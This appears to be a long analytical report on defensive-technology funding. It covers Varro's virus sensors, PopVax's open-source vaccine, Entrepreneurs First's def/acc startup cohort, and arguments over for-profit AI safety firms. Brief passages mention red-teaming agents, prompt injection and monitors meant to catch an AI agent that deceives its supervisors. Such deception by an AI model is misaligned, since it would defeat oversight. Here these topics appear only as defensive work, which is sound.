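The eight-person study appeared in July 2023, more than a year before Kanro's grant. The NIH paid for much of it, according to WashU's *Scientists develop breath test that rapidly detects COVID-19 virus*. St. Louis Magazine's *Why a St. Louis startup is giving away its pandemic-thwarting idea* reports that the professors had raised a total of $8.4 million in federal grants and $3.6 million from Flu Lab, a private foundation. Kanro helped turn the university prototype into something a factory could make.

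Varro opened a laboratory in St. Louis in September 2025, with a clean room where it intends to finish the sensors, and it has more than 20 employees. Riske puts the cost of the facility at $42.5 million, more than twice Kanro's grant, so the facility must have had other funding if the figure is right.

The company is also replacing the printed carbon electrodes used in the clinical tests with silicon chips, which a wafer manufacturer can produce cheaply in large numbers. Varro will then attach the nanobodies itself. Because a new surface can affect how well nanobodies attach and how clean the signal is, Varro will have to measure accuracy again with the new chips.

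Varro planned to run clinical trials in the 2026–27 flu season, apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and have the breath test on the market by the end of 2027. The test would detect Covid, influenza A and B, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). In May 2026, Cortex (2026), the innovation district where Varro is based, still described the company as working toward a breath test. On its developer page, Varro warns that the FDA has not evaluated the system and that nobody should use it for diagnosis.

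### The air monitor

Finding a virus in a room is harder than finding it in someone's breath because the room's air dilutes it. The prototype that Puthussery and colleagues built draws in about 1,000 liters of air a minute and spins it around a glass chamber with a wet inner wall. Particles hit the wall and end up in about 15 milliliters of liquid. After five minutes, the machine has collected particles from about five cubic meters of air and passes part of the liquid to the sensor.

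The monitor could detect as few as 7 to 35 copies of the virus's genetic material per cubic meter, depending on the variant. Earlier studies of hospitals and patients' rooms had found from 2 to 94,000 copies, so the monitor should detect the virus in most contaminated rooms but might miss the lowest concentrations. It was five times as sensitive to the delta variant as to an early strain from Washington State, probably because mutations changed how firmly the nanobody bound to the virus, and a future mutation could weaken that bond.

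In the laboratory, the researchers sprayed inactivated virus into the air to test whether the whole system could detect it. The system detected 10 of 13 samples of the early strain (77 percent) and 5 of 6 samples of an omicron variant (83 percent). With so few samples, one more miss would have lowered the omicron figure to 67 percent.

The researchers also sent the machine to the apartments of two infected people. PCR tests found the virus in all seven air samples and in none from a control room. This showed that the wet chamber can collect virus in a real home, but not whether the sensor can detect it there amid dust, cooking fumes and anything else in the air. The prototype was also about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, at 75 to 80 decibels, which would be hard to tolerate in a classroom.

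### Giving the design away

Tom Cirrito was skeptical of open source at first. He says in St. Louis Magazine's *How Varro plans to make money while giving away its pathogen-detecting breakthroughs* that his team began to consider it only when Buterin's money was at stake. The magazine's earlier article reports that Varro already had the idea in mind, but also quotes him joking that "$20 million is great motivation." Kanro's condition probably changed what the company did, and that change is easier to trace to the grant than any of the sensor's results.

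Varro licenses its software and hardware drawings on "copyleft" terms, which let anyone copy, change and sell the designs but require them to share their own versions on similar terms. Those licenses rest on copyright, which protects a drawing much better than the device it shows. Patents cover the device, so Varro needed to deal with them separately.

Varro promises in its *Patent Pledge* not to bring patent suits against people who make, use or sell products based on its open designs, and the promise covers patents it obtains later. Anyone who buys a patent from Varro must agree to honor the pledge and to bind any later buyer to it. Without that clause, a manufacturer could build a business on an open design and then be sued by the patent's new owner.

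The pledge still leaves a manufacturer with some risks:

- Varro can withdraw its promise from anyone who sues it for patent infringement, or who challenges one of the pledged patents or even threatens to. Withdrawal is retroactive, so a manufacturer could become liable for devices it had already sold.
- Some of the inventions came from federally funded research. Anyone who sells products based on them in the United States must make those products substantially in the United States, unless Varro obtains a waiver. A factory in Kenya could supply Kenyan clinics but not American ones.
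- Varro can waive only its own rights. WashU still owns the core technology and has licensed it to Varro on terms that allow open source. The pledge covers patents from federally funded research but excludes patents that belong entirely to others. A careful manufacturer would ask for written confirmation that the university's patents are included.

People must also sign the pledge before Varro gives them access to the technical files. The company says its first-generation designs are available and that it will share newer ones as the work advances. This is more open than is usual in medical diagnostics, but less open than letting anyone download the designs anonymously.

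Varro hopes to make money by selling sensors to other companies, which might use them to invent a better breath test or a detector for poultry farms. Tom Cirrito expects that most of these companies would find it cheaper to buy sensors from Varro than to make their own. He expects lower profit margins than a company with a protected design would have, but many more sales. In 2025 he described Varro's manufacturing capacity as "essentially infinite," because chip factories can make so many sensors at once. In the earlier article he had admitted that nobody, including Varro, had yet worked out how to make the sensors both well and cheaply.

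Varro's plan depends on manufacturing remaining difficult for others after Varro has mastered it. The company may lose the sales it is counting on if it publishes enough detail for a competent factory to copy its process. But if it withholds the crucial know-how, a health ministry in a poor country will have a free design and still need to buy the main component from Varro in St. Louis. The ministry might accept that if the price is low, but it would not have the independence that Buterin wants from open hardware.

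Aaron Williamson, a lawyer who has worked on open-source software and hardware since 2008, told St. Louis Magazine that open source "is not a business model." It can help a company win users and trust, but the company still has to give customers a reason to come back and pay. He also noted that open hardware has mostly remained a niche for hobbyists. Varro has hired Addie Cobb, who has spent decades building open-source communities, to find outside developers. The number of products those developers build with Varro's sensors would be a better sign of success than the number of people who sign the pledge.

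### The BREATHE program

Varro is also part of a much larger public effort. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency, has committed up to $156 million over five years to a program called BREATHE, which aims to make buildings detect and remove airborne threats automatically. ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality* lists four teams, each with its own sensor:

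| Team leader | Sensor | Where the team will demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Nanobodies | Daycare centers |
| Mayo Clinic | CRISPR, a gene-recognition method, in tiny droplets | Emergency departments in three states |
| Poppy Health | Electrical detection of genetic material | 60 schools |
| SafeTraces | PCR on a printed array | Military medical centers |

The agency is therefore comparing several approaches and has not chosen Varro's as the best. It also ties payment to milestones. WashU's *Disrupting infectious diseases* reports that Virginia Tech's team will get $20 million at first and up to $40 million in total, and that WashU will receive $15 million of this to develop the sensor with Varro. It does not give Varro's own share.

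The team wants to detect 25 viruses, bacteria, fungi and allergens in real time. Software will combine the sensor readings with information about the building to estimate the risk to the people inside. When the risk is high, the building will bring in more outdoor air, filter the air more or switch on ultraviolet lamps in the ducts. The team hopes to cut respiratory illness by 25 percent.

Frequent readings for many targets could produce a lot of false alarms. A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes, as the WashU prototype did, takes 288 a day. With 25 targets, that makes 7,200 tests. If one test in a thousand gave a false positive, the building would have about seven false alarms a day. That would be intolerable if each one emptied a daycare center, but much less serious if it just turned up the fans for half an hour, which is how the team expects the system to work most of the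 time.

Daycare centers are a sensible place to start because children there are often sick, so a real reduction in illness should show up sooner. But a fall in illness would not by itself show that the sensor was useful, since the fans, filters and lamps clean the air. A fair trial would include some centers that clean their air all day without a sensor. If their children stayed just as healthy, the sensor's main benefit would be a lower energy bill.

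### PopVax's vaccine

Soham Sankaran founded PopVax in late 2021 with less than $50,000, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026). PopVax now has more than 100 people. Balvi and the Gates Foundation have together given $20 million for its first vaccine, PVX-001, but PopVax does not say how much each gave. For its technology and other vaccines, it has raised another $6 million from the Gates Foundation, Renaissance Philanthropy and a US government agency that prepares for medical emergencies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, led an equity investment of more than $7.5 million.

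PVX-001 is an mRNA vaccine. It gives a person's cells genetic instructions for making a harmless protein that the immune system learns to attack. The first Covid vaccines used the spike protein of one strain and blocked infection less well as the virus changed. PopVax is targeting the whole group of sarbecoviruses, which includes the viruses behind Covid and the 2003 SARS outbreak as well as relatives that live in bats. Built In's *PopVax* describes the vaccine as "multi-epitope", meaning it presents several features that the immune system can recognize, so a virus would have to change more of them to escape.

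PopVax uses machine learning to propose proteins, tests them in the laboratory, and uses the results in the next round of designs. It then writes the instructions for the chosen protein into mRNA and wraps the mRNA in tiny particles of fat, using fats it developed itself, because bare mRNA breaks down quickly and enters cells poorly. The company wants the vaccine to keep in an ordinary refrigerator at 4 to 8 degrees Celsius, which would help clinics without a deep freezer.

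PopVax sees the Covid vaccine partly as practice for emergencies. It expects AI to make it easier for people without scientific training to create new pathogens, and it wants to be able to design a vaccine quickly and have factories in many places make it. Low costs in India may also help Balvi's money go further. By its own estimate, PopVax can try ten times as many ideas per dollar as comparable companies in the United States or Europe.

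A vaccine is harder to copy from open-source materials than software is. Copying published code produces the same program at once, but a factory copying an mRNA vaccine needs the genetic sequence, the recipe for the fat particles, the production steps, and the tests that show whether a batch is pure. It may also need permission to use patents, and regulators will want evidence that its version matches the original. If PopVax published the sequence but kept its fats proprietary, other manufacturers would have to use different ones and might have to repeat much of the testing.

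PopVax calls PVX-001 open source but does not specify which of these parts it will release. It applies the label only to this vaccine, and plans to sell other new medicines in the United States to fund its growth. The open vaccine may therefore be a grant-funded exception within a fairly conventional drug company.

In *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives*, a 2024 talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon, Sankaran also argued for openness on the grounds that distrust may keep people from using good vaccines and that greater transparency could help. An independent laboratory could sequence the mRNA in a vial and check that it matched the published recipe. Most patients can't do this themselves, so the benefit depends on whether they trust the laboratory more than they trust the manufacturer.

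In March 2026 PopVax reached a production milestone toward its first trial. According to Live Bitcoin News, Buterin responded on X that "the d/acc roadmap is shipping". That was generous, since the vaccine had not yet entered a human trial. PopVax makes clinical doses at its own facility in Hyderabad under the quality rules for human medicines. Learning to do this was a considerable achievement for a new company, but clean, consistent production doesn't show that the vaccine is effective.

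The company planned to begin a Phase I trial in Australia in mid-2026, but it is unclear whether the trial has started. A Phase I trial typically gives a new vaccine to a few dozen healthy volunteers to check its safety and find a suitable dose. Researchers can also mix the volunteers' blood with several coronaviruses to see how many their antibodies block. But a trial this small cannot show whether the vaccine prevents illness, and nobody can run an ordinary field trial against a bat virus that has never infected people.

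GBP511, a competing vaccine with a very similar aim, reached human trials before PVX-001. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) reports that testing had begun in Australia. Researchers at the University of Washington helped to invent GBP511, and the South Korean company SK bioscience is running the trial. If both vaccines work, PVX-001 will matter mainly for its openly published recipe and its price. PopVax's different design could still provide broad protection if GBP511 fails.

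### Clean-air research at two universities

The gifts to UC San Diego and Maryland total $24.4 million, more than Kanro gave Varro, and funded research rather than a product. Maryland's gift brings funding for the air projects counted so far to about $25 million.

A simple calculation supports air disinfection. In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus is inversely proportional to how fast it is removed or destroyed. Suppose ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, and ultraviolet lamps destroy as much virus as ten more air changes an hour would. The total rises from 2 to 12, which cuts the virus to about 17 percent of its original level. A second set of lamps would raise the total to 22 and cut the virus to about 9 percent. A school with little money could therefore get most of the benefit from the first set.

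Cleaning the air will usually reduce infections by less than it reduces the level of virus. Someone sitting beside a sick person may inhale the virus before the air carries it to a lamp, and people also catch diseases at home and on the bus. If half of pupils' infections happened at school and clean air prevented 80 percent of those, total infections would fall by 40 percent. Researchers can measure the virus level in a test chamber within hours, but a trial that counts infections needs many buildings, because one sick child can start an outbreak and a few outbreaks could make good equipment look useless, or the reverse.

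It is unclear which findings the two gifts have paid for. Research groups often combine money from several sources, so Buterin's money did not necessarily fund a given paper on airborne disease from either university. The papers' acknowledgments would help to settle this.

### How far each project has come

The vaccine, the breath test and the air monitor are not yet products. PopVax has reported laboratory results for its vaccine, PVX-001, but none from humans. Varro tried its breath test in humans before Kanro's grant, using electrodes that it is now replacing. The air monitor has only laboratory results, but it may reach the market before the breath test because, according to Riske, it doesn't need FDA clearance.

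| Project | Step reached | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|
| Varro's breath test | Human test | A larger trial with the new chips, then FDA clearance |
| Varro's air monitor | Laboratory result | Accurate readings from the sensor in occupied buildings |
| PopVax's PVX-001 | Laboratory result | Safety and antibody results from the Australian trial |
| UC San Diego and Maryland research | Not graded | Published findings that credit the gifts |

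## The Entrepreneurs First program for defensive startups

Entrepreneurs First (EF) invests in people before they have a company. In autumn 2024 it ran a London program for founders who wanted to build defensive technology. EF expected a return on its money, so these founders needed paying customers, unlike many of Balvi's grantees. EF has not published a list of the participants or their companies. Three companies it presented to investors in spring 2025 fit the theme, but EF does not say whether any of them came from the program. Two of the three have since raised a total of $9.4 million.

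### Why Clifford chose startups

Matt Clifford came to def/acc from government work. In 2023 he advised the UK government on setting up its AI Safety Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He then took leave from EF to help lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. When he returned, he considered what he could do about AI in the private sector, and in his launch post of May 2024 he decided to "strengthen the shield" by helping people build defensive AI companies.

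He argued that better defenses are "close to a free lunch" whatever a person thinks of regulation or popular movements. For example, people who want strict rules for AI and people who want none can both welcome software that stops a cyberattack. He wasn't arguing against regulation, and he accepted that technology alone would not save anyone.

Clifford's argument works less well for missile defense, his own example, than for some other kinds of defense. He had been reading Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, and remarked that the book would end after a few pages if missile defense were better. Jacobsen's war starts with a single missile. A shield that stops 95 percent of missiles would probably stop that one, but it would let through 50 out of 1,000, and a rival who feared the shield might build more missiles to overwhelm it. A vaccine or a software patch has no such drawback.

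He asked founders to consider five problems:

- How can a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, go well?
- What will governments need if terrorists and other attackers gain much stronger cyber capabilities?
- How can people keep a shared sense of reality when others are trying to mislead them? Clifford suggested "Community notes for everything".
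- How can people keep control over their own lives in a world of powerful AI?
- How can societies prevent, detect or limit another pandemic, whether natural or engineered?

Clifford promised to run the program himself and to advise every team EF funded. He also recruited speakers and advisers, including Kate Bingham, who had led the UK's Vaccine Taskforce; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Microsoft offered startups in the cohort up to $350,000 in credits for its cloud computing service. It took no shares in return, but became the program's exclusive cloud partner.

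### From individual to company

Entrepreneurs First tries to increase the number of entrepreneurs by finding people who might make good founders and helping them meet, while most accelerators choose among companies that already exist. In McKinsey's *Entrepreneur First CEO Matt Clifford on early stage talent investing*, Clifford complained that other investors treat the supply of entrepreneurs as fixed.

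EF's staff often contact candidates first. *Reflecting on my time at Entrepreneur First* (capsenz, 2024) describes joining the cohort that ran from April to July 2024, just before def/acc. James Richards of EF messaged capsenz on LinkedIn, asked about their work, motivations and personal situation, and suggested applying. A few more interviews followed. Richards was also the contact for people interested in def/acc, so he may well have recruited for it in the same way.

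Participants then had 12 weeks to look for a cofounder and an idea, with a stipend for living expenses. In return, EF got an option to invest at the end. In *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*, Castillo (2023) describes moving to Berlin for an earlier cohort, speaking to more than 100 potential customers in three months, and pitching with his cofounder to EF's investment committee, which turned them down. Any count of the def/acc participants would therefore probably include people who never received an investment.

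Teams that EF funded spent another 12 weeks preparing for a seed round, usually a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and could do so at EF's office in San Francisco. Clifford also made an exception for def/acc by accepting applications from existing teams. He planned to take very few, and they would get EF's investment at the start.

### What EF's money bought

EF paid $125,000 for 8 percent of a company that might be two people and a prototype. This valued the company at $1,562,500 including EF's cash, or about $1.44 million without it.

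EF invested a second $125,000 through a "most favored nation" SAFE, which sets no valuation at first. If the company later offers another investor a SAFE on better terms, EF can take those terms too. The most valuable term is usually the cap, the highest valuation at which the investor's money converts into shares. A lower cap gives the investor a larger part of the company.

Suppose the next investors put in $500,000 through SAFEs with a $5 million cap, and EF takes the same cap. Under the standard "post-money" form, the $5 million includes the shares that all the SAFEs turn into. EF's second $125,000 therefore becomes 2.5 percent of the company, and the new investors' $500,000 becomes 10 percent. Together, these new shares make up 12.5 percent of the company, which dilutes EF's original 8 percent to 7 percent. EF then owns 9.5 percent in total.

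| Owner | After EF's first $125,000 | After the SAFEs turn into shares | After a seed round that sells 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 92% | 80.5% | 64.4% |
| EF | 8% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| Other SAFE investors | 0% | 10% | 8% |
| Seed investors | 0% | 0% | 20% |

This example, which leaves out shares for employees, shows that EF's two equal payments buy very different stakes. With a $10 million cap, the second payment would give EF only 1.25 percent, so founders who impress the next investors give up less.

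In its deal with Varro, by contrast, Kanro took no shares but required an open design. Clifford's published terms don't require this, so a def/acc founder could keep their code secret and patent their inventions.

### The companies that fit the theme

EF has not disclosed how many people joined the def/acc cohort, how many companies it funded there, or the names of those companies. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name any companies either. Clifford describes def/acc in one sentence on his personal website as a program he ran in 2024, and he does not connect it to any of the EF companies he mentions.

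The best clue to which companies were in the def/acc cohort is Entrepreneurs First's April 2025 demo day, an event where founders pitch to investors. A team that entered on September 2, 2024 and completed both 12-week stages would have finished in mid-February 2025. Entrepreneurs First listed 24 companies for the demo day. Most had no obvious link to defense and sold products such as video advertising software or help for landlords. Three worked on security or military defense: HelmGuard AI, Mutable Tactics and Parakeet Security. Their dates and products make them plausible members of the def/acc cohort, but the list doesn't label them as such.

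HelmGuard has raised the most money and changed its pitch the most. Its chief executive, John Daley, spent eight years as an executive at the data company Palantir, where he led a cybersecurity deal worth $200 million over five years, according to Entrepreneurs First's profile of HelmGuard. His cofounder, Jack Miller, had done research on AI security. In April 2025 they were offering "the first cybersecurity superintelligence platform" and running trials at financial firms. By September 2026 they were selling software that automates risk and compliance checks. Tech.eu's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to move compliance beyond paperwork* (2026) explains that companies usually assess risks, such as those posed by a supplier, through questionnaires and documents. HelmGuard's AI agents instead examine data in the companies' own systems. EF joined the $7.3 million seed round, which two other investors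 led.

Even honest answers to a questionnaire can be out of date by the time anyone reads them, so checking the systems directly could reveal a weakness before an attacker finds it. SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security* describes HelmGuard's checks as continuous. But a bank may also buy the product mainly to satisfy its regulator with fewer staff, so HelmGuard could succeed as a business and add little to anyone's safety. A fall in successful attacks on its customers would be better evidence of protection than its sales.

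Mutable Tactics makes software that lets groups of military drones work together. Drones often lose contact with their operators, especially when an enemy jams the signal. Martin (2026) writes in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round to help military defence drones operate* that the software lets drones in the air, at sea or on the ground keep making decisions when they lose contact. The company raised $2.1 million in March 2026 from investors including EF and the UK government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. It had earlier beaten 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian competition for stopping hostile drones.

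Shooting down an attacking drone is defensive, but an army could use the same coordination software to attack. Nielsen had pointed out this ambiguity, and Clifford gave no rule for deciding when a weapon counts as defensive, so an investor has to judge by the likely buyer. Mutable Tactics has a British government fund among its shareholders, which gives some reassurance to people who trust the British government.

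Parakeet Security protects AI systems that talk to people, such as the voice agents that answer a company's phone. Its founders include audio researchers who worked on Amazon's Alexa and Nova, according to CyberSecTools' *Parakeet Security*. At the demo day, the company had six trials, nine design partnerships and possible deals worth $250,000. It does not appear to have announced a funding round since.

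A broader definition of defense would also include ChronosDx, which was developing a chip to detect signs of disease in under 20 minutes, though EF presented it as a tool for ordinary diagnosis. No company on the list was working specifically on outbreaks or a shared sense of reality, two of the five problems Clifford had set. HelmGuard, Mutable Tactics and Parakeet sell to customers who already pay for protection: regulated companies, armed forces and businesses that use AI.

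None of the three is known to have closed. This is weak evidence about the cohort's survival rate, because the April list would have left out any def/acc team that broke up in January 2025 or that EF declined to fund.

### The hackathon with BlueDot Impact

The clearest sequel to def/acc was a 12-hour hackathon in London that EF and BlueDot Impact, an organization that runs courses on AI safety, held in the second half of 2025. At a hackathon, small teams each build a working prototype. Muthu recalls in *Hacking away at p(doom)* that he and a fellow intern, Prince, organized the event in two weeks without EF's explicit permission. EF tolerated the plan but wouldn't spend much on it, so BlueDot paid most of the costs.

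According to its event page, Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon* required every project to contribute to AI safety or security and to be "venture scalable", meaning that it could grow into the kind of large business venture investors look for. Suggested projects included a detector for AI-generated voice fraud and tools for testing models. More than 160 people registered for about 30 places. Clifford gave the opening talk, and a dozen teams took part.

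The winning team, Crux, worked on converting programs from the languages C and C++ into Rust. Programmers who use C can easily let a program read or write the wrong part of memory, and attackers exploit such mistakes. Rust blocks many of them before the program runs. Second place went to Socrates, an automated agent that invents conversations to provoke dangerous behavior from an AI model so that developers can find it first. SecureMCP took third place with a tool against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

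Muthu and Prince argue that impact is magnitude times direction. They think people in AI safety care a lot about working in the right direction and too little about scale, which startups can reach because donations don't limit their growth. But this formula also weakens their case, because if the need for revenue pulls a company in a harmful direction, its size makes the harm worse. They concede that keeping a company on course is hard, and reassure readers mainly by pointing to startups that are already trying.

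The immediate results were modest. Two participants applied to EF, and one winner arranged a work trial at Workshop Labs, a startup that sponsored the event. At least one person kept working on SecureMCP. Muthu does not report anyone founding a company. BlueDot and the sponsors liked the event enough to plan another for November 22.

### Later cohorts and Clifford's departure

Microsoft invited readers to register their interest in "future cohorts" of def/acc, but no second cohort seems to have followed. EnSpire Oxford's *Entrepreneur First*, a University of Oxford listing for EF's spring 2025 program in London, describes a general search for exceptional people who want to start a company. Its listing for the summer program uses the same description.

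EF held another demo day in October 2025, with 20 companies. According to TBPN Digest's *Entrepreneur First's Alice Bentinck on finding pre-idea founders and running demo day* (2025), the main theme was young founders bringing AI to old industries. Jack Clark opened his keynote with AI's risk to human existence, so the worry behind def/acc was still present even though EF no longer selected companies for it. A later EF invitation listed defense alongside other sectors, including construction and consumer AI.

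In March 2026, EF raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.3 billion. *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026) attributes part of EF's success to a decision about two years earlier to send companies to the United States for at least 12 weeks after the first stage. *Entrepreneurs First raises $200M to support early-stage founders* (Laoun, 2026) reports that each company now gets $250,000 at first and can receive up to $5 million later. The initial sum is the same as in the def/acc program, but the later money could matter a lot to a company with a product that takes a long time to develop, such as a medical test. EF has not reserved any of that money for defensive technology.

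In 2026 Clifford also gave up his executive role at EF and became non-executive chair, a one-day-a-week job according to de la Maza in *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*. In September he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. He had intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. But Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reports that he announced his resignation within a week, as senior MPs pressed him about the conflict of interest. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for ARIA, told Parliament that Clifford would stay until November 6 and keep out of decisions that could favor Anthropic.

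The loss of his time matters more for def/acc than the conflict does. He had designed the program with himself as its director and an adviser to each team. EF could run a defensive cohort without him, but nobody there has publicly taken over the idea, and the interns who revived part of it for a day have finished their internships.

### How much the label added

Clifford wrote that he wanted to see more great companies of this kind. Even a complete list of companies would not show whether he succeeded, because some of the founders would have built similar companies anyway. EF also offers every cohort a stipend, possible cofounders and money, so the def/acc theme could add something only by attracting people who would not otherwise have applied, turning participants toward defensive ideas, or giving them better advisers.

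The def/acc label probably had the least influence on Mutable Tactics, since one of its founders was a former soldier who likely would have been interested in military technology without it. Defence Online (2026) dates the company to August 2024 and identifies its founders as Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote, a robotics specialist. That date is before the last entry date for def/acc, so they may have entered as an existing team, or they may have joined early, since Clifford offered to start helping people as soon as they had a place.

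Daley had sold cybersecurity at Palantir, so he might well have started a security company without def/acc, though perhaps not with Miller. The program is more likely to have influenced Parakeet. Its founders are researchers who know how to build voice systems, and they could have made a sales or customer service agent, as other EF companies did. The program's focus on defense might have persuaded them to protect such agents instead. This is a guess based on the founders' careers, since they have not explained their choice publicly.

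EF also produced security startups with no visible link to the def/acc label. Two founders started Sefira AI there in 2024 to protect AI applications from attack, and EF's profile of the company doesn't mention def/acc. One founder had created an effective altruism club at his university, so he probably already knew the arguments about AI risk. Sefira may still have come from Clifford's program, but if it came from another cohort, EF's usual methods were already producing companies like Parakeet.

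Comparison with the previous demo day gives only weak evidence that the theme had an effect. Entrepreneurs First listed 11 companies in January 2025, none of them in cybersecurity or military defense, while the April list had three. If three such companies were placed at random among the 35 on the two lists combined, all three would land in the April group about 31 percent of the time.

On this evidence, the label may have added one or two defensive companies, and possibly none. That could still be worthwhile, because it took few extra resources. EF's standard investment in three companies comes to $750,000, which it would otherwise have invested in other startups in the hope of a similar profit. The main extra resource was several months of Clifford's attention. EF could give a much firmer answer by publishing the names of the cohort's companies, including those that failed, and what each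 founder had planned to do before hearing of def/acc.

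## Whether investor-backed companies can supply protection that everyone shares

Clifford hoped that founders could profit by protecting people. Too little is public about his cohort to judge whether they can, but other companies with much more money have tried to do the same by testing AI models, controlling AI agents and developing defenses against engineered diseases. Investors have readily backed protection that customers buy for themselves, but have put less into protection for people who never pay. When they do fund protection for those people, they seem to expect a government or an AI company to pay for it.

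### The case for companies

The fullest case for startups is *AI safety needs startups*, by Lysander Mawby, who is building an AI safety company, and Josh Landes, who works at BlueDot Impact. They concede that "markets are terrible at pricing safety", but they think nonprofits and researchers lack the money, feedback and routes to customers that companies have.

By one estimate, venture investors put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. One company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Flapping Airplanes is a general AI research lab, so its round shows how quickly investors can commit money but is weak evidence that they want to fund safety work. A company can also offer shares to its first employees, which a nonprofit cannot do.

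Mawby and Landes care just as much about putting research into practice. A bank manager who would never read a paper on AI deception can still buy software that guards against it. They compare AI to card payments. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a processor and a card network before it reaches the bank, and each of them can stop fraud. A request to an AI model also passes through several companies' software, so a safety product can work at points that the model's developer doesn't control.

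Sales also give a company information. A grant-funded team can spend years on the wrong problem as long as grantmakers like its work, while a company without customers soon closes. Sales are a useful guide when the buyers are also the people protected. They could be misleading for an outbreak detector, which may sell badly even if it is worth far more to the public than it costs.

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, makes a more conditional case in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the work people do.) He thinks a safety company helps only if the product its customers want also reduces the most extreme risks. Otherwise, he considers it a bad idea, because its staff will shift to less useful work to make sales.

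Hobbhahn's best candidate is monitoring. Software that stops an AI agent from leaking a firm's passwords may, with improvements, stop a later agent that is deliberately deceiving its supervisors. This assumes that later systems will work much like today's, and Hobbhahn accepts that people who reject the assumption should also reject his conclusion. He also wrote that nobody had yet verified the broad demand he expected.

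He wants investors' money partly because he expects AI to do more of the safety research. He estimated that an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for this work in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide the money faster than donors would.

If safety products are profitable, other companies might build them anyway, but Hobbhahn expects companies that care only about profit to do it less well, because people have to prepare for extreme risks before customers have seen any damage. Mawby and Landes add that markets can leave an obvious gap open for years, and that filling it six months sooner could matter a great deal.

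### The case against

Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, tells people to try a nonprofit first. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, she argues that for-profits "massively distort your incentives" because customers usually want to improve their own lives. She grants that donors also distort a nonprofit's choices slightly, but says most of them at least want to improve the world.

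People who doubt that companies can supply shared protection usually cite OpenAI. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit* recounts that OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. About half of its safety researchers left that year. The essay still defends companies, using the example of Anthropic, which first gave its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. It argues that a company can make money by being the one that customers trust.

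Both examples are companies that compete to build the most capable models, so their history is an imperfect guide to the future of a firm that sells monitors instead. But monitors can still speed up that competition. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was thinking of building monitors himself, worried that they would mainly make AI reliable enough for more businesses to use, which would make it more profitable to develop. Apollo replied that the effect would be tiny compared with that of the hundreds of people who work full-time on stronger models. A critic of Mawby and Landes made the related point that labs might treat each new safety technique as permission to go faster at the same level of risk.

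Mawby and Landes partly accept two of the other objections. They expect many startups with a strong safety plan to drift into making AI more capable, or into neighboring markets that grow faster. They welcome some of that drift, because the original plan may have been a poor one. They also admit that companies have a reason to hide what they learn, but reply that hidden research is better than none, and that companies sometimes give knowledge away, as Volvo did with its patent on the three-point seatbelt. This reply works only if companies bring new people into safety research. If they hire from nonprofits that would have published the same findings, the public loses access to that work.

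### What a venture fund needs

Even a well-meaning founder can't charge people for protection they receive anyway, and the way venture capital returns are distributed makes this problem worse.

Suppose a fund starts with $100 million and its investors want $300 million back after ten years, a return of about 12 percent a year. It puts $4 million into each of 25 young companies. Fifteen return nothing, and eight return only the $4 million invested in each. The last two must then return $268 million in total, or $134 million each, more than 33 times what the fund invested in them. If the fund owns 10 percent of each by then, each company must sell for $1.34 billion. If buyers pay ten times yearly revenue, each company needs $134 million a year in sales.

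Nobody knows in advance which two companies will succeed, so the fund has to turn away any company that could not plausibly grow that large, even one that is sure to make a modest profit.

Suppose two companies ask the fund for money. One sells software that monitors a firm's AI agents. It saves each customer $150,000 a year in losses and costs $50,000, so the company needs 2,680 customers. That is a lot, but many more firms than that use AI agents.

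The other company spends $20 million a year on an early-warning system that tests sewage and air for new diseases. Suppose the chance of a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion is 2 percent a year, and earlier warning would cut the damage by 1 percent. The system is worth 0.02 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $2 billion a year. But if 30 hospital groups and airlines subscribe at $200,000 a year each, the company takes in $6 million and loses $14 million.

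It can't solve this by keeping its alerts secret from people who don't subscribe. An airline that suddenly cancels flights gives the news away.

| | Agent monitor | Early-warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $402 million | $2 billion |
| Yearly sales | $134 million | $6 million |
| Share of the benefit the company collects | 33% | 0.3% |

If *B* is the yearly benefit, *s* the share of it that the company collects and *R* the revenue the fund needs, the fund invests only when *sB* ≥ *R*. The early-warning system creates five times as much benefit as the monitor, so its company would need to collect only 6.7 percent of that benefit to reach *R*. These numbers are invented, and a fund that accepts a lower return could back smaller companies. But accepting a lower return or waiting longer for it wouldn't make the early-warning company viable, because its sales don't cover its costs.

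Real investors have lately behaved much like the fund. In October and November 2026, four companies that watch or control AI agents at work raised $34.5 million between them:

- Dante Security raised $10 million to trace agents and give each one a human owner, as reported by Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*.
- Vero Security raised $11 million to police the AI tools that staff use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*, notes that most big firms still add AI security to somebody's existing job.
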